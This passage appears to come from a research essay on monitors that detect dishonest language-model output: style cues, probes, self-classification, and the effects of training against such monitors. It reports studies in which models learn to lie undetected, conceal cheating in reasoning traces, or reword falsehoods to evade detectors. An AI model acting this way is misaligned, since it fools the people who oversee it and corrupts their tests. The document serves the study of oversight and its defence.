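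A monitor's precision depends on how common deception is, so its precision on a test shouldn't be used to predict its precision in a product. If the hedge monitor had the same true and false positive rates everywhere, its precision would be 64% to 80% at the rates of active deception in *SWE-DeceptionBench* but 1.8% or less on GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic. Developers should report the two rates separately so that operators can calculate precision for their own base rate.

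### Asking the model, or looking inside it

A monitor can check more than style. Casademunt and colleagues tested two other checks on Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which Alibaba trained to censor political topics. In the simpler check, they showed a censored model its own response as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was factually correct. For comparison, they had OpenAI's uncensored GPT-4.1 mini judge the same responses.

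Casademunt and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of untruthful responses detected and the share of truthful responses passed. The censored models scored nearly as high as GPT-4.1 mini, even though they had written the falsehoods themselves. The researchers attribute the remaining inaccuracy mostly to the models' limited ability or to ambiguous responses, and little of it to censorship. GPT-4.1 mini was a demanding comparison because the reference facts used to label the responses came from its own answers.

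Asking a model to confess was less reliable. When asked in a follow-up in the same conversation, Qwen3-32B still detected many of its falsehoods but raised more false alarms. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. Presenting the text as someone else's work seems to make a large difference.

Casademunt and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on 306 pairs of examples. Each pair contained the same sentence twice, such as a statement that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes performed almost as well as self-classification on the smaller Qwen model and worse on the larger one. They use much less computation, because self-classification often requires the model to write a long response.

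The wording within each pair was identical, so the probes could not have learned to recognize a style of lying. In principle, this makes them a useful complement to a style monitor. The researchers set the probes' threshold to flag 1% of responses to ordinary requests, but the false positive rate on honest answers about Tiananmen Square could be quite different.

Results may well be worse elsewhere, because the researchers chose questions that often drew false answers from Qwen3-32B and left out the hardest responses to judge, those on which their measures of honesty disagreed. Asking whether a response is factually correct detects errors as well as lies. It works on censored models because they have learned many of the facts they suppress, but it will not reveal an honest mistake that the model repeats when asked.

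In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested probes on six models of different sizes. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and international law. Four were ordinary Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and two were versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The probes then read each model's internal activity at the end of the argument.

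| Model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smallest models (1.5 billion parameters) | About 50%, the same as guessing |
| Ordinary models with 7 or 14 billion parameters | 70–80% |
| Reasoning model with 7 billion parameters | Over 90% |

The small models may have done badly partly because they didn't follow instructions well. Only 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the largest's. Boxo and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judge the arguments from the text alone. They consider the probes competitive with these judges, particularly for larger models. GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 points more accurate than GPT-4o mini, so the accuracy of a text-based check depends heavily on which model is used as the judge.

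Boxo and colleagues screened the arguments with a checklist that included whether the language was "persuasive and formal". Right and wrong arguments therefore probably had a similar register, and the probes must have relied on something else, which need not have been deception. The researchers removed the direction in the internal activity that a probe used, then trained a new probe on what was left. They could repeat this about 20 times for the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 times for some larger ones before accuracy fell to chance. This may mean that deception is represented in many ways, or only that the two sets of arguments differed in many ways. A model told to defend a wrong answer also has to produce weaker reasons, and a probe could detect that. The researchers doubt that arguing for an assigned answer amounts to true deception.

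Base rates limit these methods too. If 1% of responses were dishonest, a probe that correctly classified 90% of dishonest responses and 90% of honest ones would flag many honest responses, and only 8% of those it flagged would be dishonest.

Developers can also read the model's reasoning trace. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those limited to the model's actions and final output. But in some cases the reasoning looked honest and only the final response presented unchecked work as finished, so a monitor that read only the trace missed it. OpenAI also found that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information than those of earlier models. So the final response is still worth checking, though a reader would catch most of these cases from its claims rather than its style.

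### Testing whether style adds anything

An operator who already has one of these checks needs to know whether a measure of style would catch dishonest responses that the check misses. A higher true positive rate alone doesn't show this, because flagging more responses, even at random, will catch more of the dishonest ones.

Suppose a probe catches 60% of dishonest responses and flags 1% of honest ones. The operator adds a rule that also flags every response containing a hedge, and hedges appear at the same rates as in the detective game. If the two signals are independent, the combination catches 72% of dishonest responses but flags 17% of honest ones. If the probe's scores for honest and dishonest responses follow bell curves with equal spread, the probe alone would catch 95% of dishonest responses with its threshold lowered to flag the same 17% of honest ones.

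The right comparison is between two classifiers with the same false positive rate, one trained on the probe's score and the other on that score plus measures of style. A researcher would set both to flag 1% of honest responses, then compare how many dishonest ones each catches. The next table estimates the result if style and the probe are independent.

| Signals used, with 1% of honest responses flagged | Dishonest responses caught |
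|---|---|
| Probe alone | 60% |
| Probe and hedges | 61% |
| Probe and a style measure as good as the detective game's four-feature classifier | 67% |

The gain of 7 percentage points in the last row would be useful, but it depends on a classifier that scored well partly because its deceptive chatbot had instructions to divert questions. The gain would shrink if style and the probe tended to catch the same responses. A language model that judges the text is even more likely than the probe to catch the same responses as a style monitor, because it reads the same words and may already take a sudden slogan into account.

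Neither Casademunt and colleagues nor Boxo and colleagues tested style in this way. The nearest evidence comes from Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, and it concerns errors rather than dishonesty. They found that adding the hedging rate to their word-based classifier did not significantly improve it.

A proper test would need topics and models that were not in the training data, because otherwise the style measures could score higher by detecting the topic. It would also need many dishonest responses, and honest ones with plenty of harmless breaks in style. OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of them. One example is enough to show that a behavior exists, but measuring a difference of a few percentage points takes hundreds. At GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts, a researcher would have to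 grade about 93,000 responses to find 300 examples.

### The case for a weak signal

Style can still be useful even if it adds little accuracy, because counting hedges takes very little computing and requires only the text. A newspaper or regulator that uses a company's model over the internet can't run a probe on the model's internal activity, and OpenAI doesn't publish its models' raw reasoning traces.

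An operator can also use an easily computed signal to choose which responses get a more demanding check. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 responses are dishonest, and that a style measure catches 38% of the dishonest ones while flagging 10% of the honest ones, as estimated earlier for the detective game's classifier. The operator sends all flagged responses to a stronger check, which catches 90% of dishonest responses and flags 1% of honest ones. Assume that the two checks are independent.

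| Method | Responses given the stronger check | Dishonest responses found | Honest responses flagged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style first, then the stronger check | 10,280 | 342 | 99 |
| Stronger check on everything | 100,000 | 900 | 990 |
| Stronger check on everything, with a stricter threshold | 100,000 | About 700 | 99 |

Screening by style cuts the number of responses that need the stronger check by about 90%. It finds nearly four times as many dishonest responses as running the stronger check on the same number of responses chosen at random. But the last row shows that running fewer checks is the only benefit. If the operator has the resources to check every response, the stronger check with a stricter threshold finds twice as many dishonest responses as screening does, with the same number of false alarms.

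Some developers already monitor all use where they consider the risk high. OpenAI, for example, monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. Style is more likely to help in ordinary chat, or where the stronger check is a human expert who can read only a few hundred responses a day.

False alarms do less harm when a flag only leads to another check. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a lie detector during model training to send suspicious responses to a more discerning and more expensive labeler. If the detector flags an honest response, the labeler wastes some time, but the flag alone does not penalize the model. The same error would do more harm if the monitor blocked the response or showed the user a warning.

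An operator who screens by style should also send a random sample of unflagged responses to the stronger check. Otherwise, the operator will find only dishonesty that comes with a change of style and cannot tell how much the screen misses.

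## What happens when models are trained against the monitor

A developer whose monitor flags dishonest responses may train the model to get fewer flags. The number of flags may then fall because the model has become more honest, or because it has learned to write dishonest responses that the monitor misses. In the second case, the true positive rate measured before training no longer applies.

### Watching, rewarding and selecting

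In the simplest arrangement, the monitor checks finished responses and a reviewer handles the ones it flags. The monitor's results don't affect how the model writes in future, so nothing pushes the model to avoid flags. The monitor's error rates can still drift as users and models change.

In direct training, the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, the score the model is trained to increase. Typically, the model writes several responses to a request, a program scores each one, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a stylistic break lowers the score, responses without breaks become more common, regardless of their content.

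A monitor can also influence training indirectly, for example when a developer compares several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate versions are honest, and 90% of the honest versions and half of the dishonest ones pass a test based on the monitor. Then 18 honest and 40 dishonest versions pass, so a passing version has a 31% chance of being honest, up from 20%. The test is informative because the dishonest versions weren't trained to pass it. If the developer instead trained every version until it passed, and this changed only their style, the chance would stay at 20%. Selection becomes more like direct training if the developer keeps building on the best-scoring version, because small changes that happen to avoid flags then accumulate.

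Other training can weaken a monitor by accident. For example, reward models that penalize hedges already change a feature that a style monitor would count. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model trained to report on its own behavior. After this training, its false claims to have run code were harder to detect, and one detector's AUC on them fell from 0.858 to 0.684. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the training may have changed how the model represents or phrases them. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), models in two of three settings began to conceal cheating in their reasoning traces when the reward depended only on the task. Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward made the concealment worse in all three.

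### What the model could learn

The mill response turns official and vague when it reaches the inquiry. If training penalized that shift in style, the model might become honest, either reporting what the inquiry found or admitting that it doesn't know. It might keep the invented inquiry but describe it in the same chatty style as the fire. Or it might hedge everything, including what it knows about the fire, so that the last sentence no longer stands out.

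A monitor that looks for breaks in style would pass all three responses. The developer would see fewer flags and could not tell which change had caused the drop. The evenly written falsehood is the worst result for readers, because they lose the only visible sign of a problem. Constant hedging is easier to notice, because a developer can compare the model's overall hedge rate with that of earlier versions, but it makes hedges useless as warnings. A real model could respond in all three ways on different questions.

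A style monitor is easy to evade because its score depends only on wording. Most false statements can be rewritten to score better without becoming any truer. The model loses no reward by changing register, but it may lose some for being unhelpful if it answers honestly that it doesn't know what the inquiry found.

Research on related detectors supports this worry. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) found that training models to shift their writing style lowered the accuracy of detectors of machine-written text by an average of 5 to 35 percentage points. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) found that text altered to fool such detectors can keep other traces of its original style, so a model that escapes one measure of style may not escape another. Those two papers concern authorship rather than honesty. On deception, *Adversarial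 Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model could reword deceptive statements so that a classifier labeled most of them truthful. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing the text of reasoning traces led models to conceal their intent while continuing to cheat.

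### An experiment with a lie detector in training

Training with a lie detector can produce either an honest model or an evasive one, depending on how the developer does it. The most detailed evidence comes from Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the background mentions that an app recommended unsuitable content to children on September 1, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if the background directly contradicts it.

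Cundy and Gleave worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, and ran some tests on smaller Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, a probe of the model's internal activity at the end of an answer, and then used the detector to screen most of the remaining examples.

The experiment simulates two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers don't recognize lies and prefer them to the truth, perhaps because the lies are more pleasant to hear. Expensive reviewers recognize every lie but see only what the detector flags. Cundy and Gleave represent these preferences as rewards:

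| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| A lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| The truth | 1 |
| A lie that the detector flags | −1 |

The rewards determine how often a simulated reviewer prefers the lie in a pair:

P(lie preferred) = e^(reward of lie) / (e^(reward of lie) + e^(reward of truth))

This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one, although the paper reports about 5% for the detected lie. With either figure, the model has an incentive to lie if it can avoid the detector.

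Cundy and Gleave then compared two ways of training on these preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model to favor the preferred answer in each fixed pair, and the model generates no answers of its own during training. With GRPO, a separate reward model first learns from the pairs to predict rewards. The model in training then writes eight answers to each question and shifts toward those with above-average predicted rewards, so it can discover successful lies that aren't in the dataset.

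GRPO also included a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, an earlier version that had not learned to lie at a substantial rate:

score = reward − β × (difference from the reference model)

The difference here is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart the two models' probabilities for an answer are. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

### When the model became honest

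With GRPO, the amount of deception depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate. When that rate was below roughly 70% to 75%, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of them. Above 90%, deception was rare. DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic true positive rates, and deception changed gradually as the true positive rate changed. The table shows results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions, and for the original model.

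| Model | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before this training | – | 22% |
| GRPO, weaker detector | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO, stronger detector | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO's lying rate of just under 25% looks less impressive because the original model lied about as often. Many of the original model's lies were trivial or came in examples where the background said outsiders were forcing the assistant to lie. DPO's main achievement was that its models did not exploit an incentive that GRPO's models did. Cundy and Gleave think DPO's models had difficulty learning what fooled the detector because they were trained on only one pair of answers per question.

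The penalty for drifting, β, mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a true positive rate of about 68%, GRPO models trained with β below 0.05 lied undetected about 90% of the time, while a large enough β brought deception close to zero. β made much less difference when the true positive rate was about 91%, and it made no significant difference to DPO.

When β was only 0.001, the answers all followed one template. Evading a detector can make a model's style more noticeable to a reader, much as DeepSeek's official answers became more formulaic over successive versions. But with the default β of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, so a developer can't rely on evasion being this easy to notice.

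These thresholds come from one dataset and from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they changed with the training setup. In one comparison, the detector needed a true positive rate of about 60% to produce an honest model with the standard reward model, but about 75% when the reward model had more precise information about which lies escaped detection. A more capable reward model might also learn to exploit a detector from fewer examples. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size.

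### What a lie earns

The reward for lying can be calculated as an average. If T is the detector's true positive rate, a lie earns −1 with probability T and 2 with probability 1 − T:

average reward for a lie = −1 × T + 2 × (1 − T) = 2 − 3T

The truth always earns 1. Lying therefore pays when 2 − 3T is greater than 1, which means when T is below one third.

The experiment's results did not match this rule. At a true positive rate of 57%, a lie should earn only 0.29 on average, yet 93% of the GRPO model's answers were deceptive. The calculation simplifies by treating every lie as equally likely to be caught. A model that learns to tell the kind of lie the detector misses lowers the true positive rate for its own answers. If that rate falls to 5%, a lie earns 1.85 on average.

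By the same reasoning, some lies should still be rewarded at a true positive rate of 90%, because the detector misses one in ten. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model then has too few examples of undetected lies to learn what they have in common. In one set of runs, it recognized about 35% of undetected lies when the detector's true positive rate was 88%, and about 55% when the rate was 70%. They doubt that this difference alone explains why deception rose from about 25% to 90% as the true positive rate fell.

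Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested whether predictable errors make a monitor easier to exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on programming tasks where it could cheat. Some runs used an artificial monitor that was given the correct verdict but randomly reversed it some of the time, so its errors had no pattern to learn. When this monitor was 90% accurate, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the models' performance after training was in line with these averages. Real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training generally did worse than the artificial ones. Average reward therefore predicts the results of training fairly well when a monitor's errors are random, but poorly when they have a pattern.

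A style monitor's errors do have a pattern, and its true positive rate may be low even before a model is trained against it. The hedge monitor in the detective game had a true positive rate of 29.8%, so under Cundy and Gleave's rewards a lie would receive 2 − 3 × 0.298 = 1.11 on average. Lying would therefore receive a slightly higher reward than telling the truth, even if the model never learned to avoid hedges.

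False positives strengthen the incentive to lie if flagged answers are penalized without review. In the main experiment, an expensive reviewer checks every flagged answer, so a flagged truth still earns 1. If the developer skipped that review and gave every flagged answer −1, the truth would earn 1 − 2F on average, where F is the false positive rate. For the hedge monitor, F is 16.6%, so the truth would earn 0.67 on average and a lie 1.11. At that false positive rate, lying would earn more than telling the truth whenever T was below 44%.

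Cundy and Gleave ran a preliminary version of this automatic penalty, which saves about 48,600 expensive reviews in their standard setup. Most models were honest when the detector's true positive rate was between 80% and 90%. Deception increased again above 90%, where false positives were more common. They suspect that truthful responses wrongly flagged as lies gave the reward model extra information about what triggers the detector.

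A developer could raise the penalty for a detected lie from 1 point to 9, and lying would then benefit the model only when T was below 9%. But that figure again assumes the model can't adapt. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor needs enough influence on the reward to suppress cheating, but that more influence also encourages evasion. In one of their harshest setups, 40% of runs ended with a model that returned only wrong answers.

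### From internal activity to style

Cundy and Gleave's detector used internal activity, so applying their results to a style monitor is an inference. The inference is stronger than it may seem, because that activity came from the original Llama model as it processed the trained models' answers. A model in training could therefore lower its score only by writing different text, not by changing its own internal activity.

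Training against a monitor could change a model's claims as well as its style. Cundy and Gleave examined three answers from a model trained to favor undetected lies, and one admitted part of the truth. Training against a lie detector might therefore turn some lies into evasions or half-truths, which a style monitor might or might not detect.

The detector's estimates also depended mostly on whether the claim was true. In one example, a few small edits made a lie true, and the estimated probability that the answer was a lie fell from above 99.9% to almost zero. The detector still detected the original lie in Russian and in verse. But it gave a probability of only 7% for a lie that Cundy and Gleave had reworded by hand to resemble truthful answers. Such rewording should work even better against a detector that ignores what an answer claims.

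Researchers do not appear to have published a test that trains a model against an honesty monitor that measures only style. Studies of lie detectors often leave out this kind of training too. *Did you lie?* (2026) compared detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, but none of the models had learned to evade them. The paper acknowledges that strong claims about a detector's reliability may require tests on models trained against it.

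The closest available test is probably another experiment by Wong and colleagues, in which Qwen3-4B wrote one-paragraph biographies of historical figures. The reward depended on the number of facts, the share that were true and the quality of the writing. Without a monitor, the model learned to write biographies with many facts but lower accuracy. The model wrote no reasoning trace, so every monitor had to use the biography or the model's internal activity as it wrote.

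A probe of that activity had caught 68% of the fabrications in the data used to build it, but it caught only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to fabricate. Even an improved training setup reduced fabrication only slightly. Using a language model to judge the text made no difference at first. When the researchers used a more capable judge, lowered its threshold and included easier subjects, the extra fabrication disappeared. The better judge could probably recognize more of the false facts. If so, its success doesn't suggest that a monitor that ignores facts would also work.

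### Training that rewards corrections

Training with detectors has sometimes reduced fabrication. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to find doubtful claims in answers by Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, and asked the model to keep, withdraw or correct each one. Other probes scored the result. These were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had checked the original claims with web searches. The complete system produced 58% fewer fabrications than the original model.

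Most of that improvement depended on the probes continuing to run after training. Of the 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the model fabricating less in the first place. Another 35 came from later fabrications becoming less likely once corrections were inserted into the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Still, the model was rewarded for dealing with doubtful claims, so a change of register alone would not earn the reward.

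A researcher can also test whether a detector still works after training. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe to discourage "theatrical" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing out steps after it has settled on an answer. Such reasoning became less common, and the unchanged probe still separated it from genuine reasoning with an AUC of 1.0. *Drop the Act* interprets this as evidence that the model changed its reasoning instead of evading the probe. A developer who trained against a style monitor could run a similar test, but would need independent labels showing which responses were dishonest.

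Evasion may also be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers further trained a model that had learned to conceal cheating in its reasoning. Afterwards, it cheated less and solved more problems properly. They did not test whether training can undo a habit of writing falsehoods without a shift in style.

### Keeping a monitor useful

The simplest precaution is to use the monitor only for observation, not for training. This preserves it as a measuring tool, but the developer gives up a possible way to make the model more honest. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect signals of good behavior because this can produce the behavior they want, though it acknowledges that such training also partly favors hidden misbehavior. That risk doesn't seem worth taking with a style monitor, because the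 signal is weak and the model can improve its score without becoming more honest.

Developers sometimes train on a signal they meant to keep out of training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI discovered that graders could see the reasoning traces of several models during training, against its own policy. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three models, including Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI found no clear damage, and Redwood mostly agrees, but it notes that the tests could have missed a rare effect, such as a model learning to leave out occasional signs of bad intentions.

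GPT-5.4 Thinking was among the affected OpenAI models. The earlier figure for how often GPT-5.4 fabricates facts depends on finding reasoning traces that contradict its responses. If the accident taught the model to omit such contradictions, the true rate could be higher than reported, though nobody has shown that this happened. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood warns more generally that developers can accidentally train on properties they meant only to measure, and then be misled by their own tests.

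A developer who trains against one monitor can hold back a second to check for evasion, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. The second monitor should use different information from the first. When Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming tasks against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. Two style monitors with different lists of hedges would probably share even more weaknesses. A better second check would compare claims with documents. The developer also has to limit how often the second monitor's results influence decisions, because repeatedly choosing model versions by its score can favor versions that evade it too.

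Most importantly, someone should check flagged content against evidence before the flag affects any reward. An honest response then isn't penalized for changing register, and the model doesn't benefit from making a false one sound smoother. Random checks of unflagged responses also help to show what a monitor misses, and a model can't learn to avoid them.

However, random checks alone can be too sparse to deter lying. In one of Cundy and Gleave's calculations, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and the developer can afford 18,000 expensive reviews. If the developer chose answers to review at random, it would check 15% of them, and the average reward for a lie would still be about 1.5, more than for the truth. Using a detector that catches 80% of lies to choose the answers would reduce that average to −0.4, provided that the model did not learn to evade the detector.
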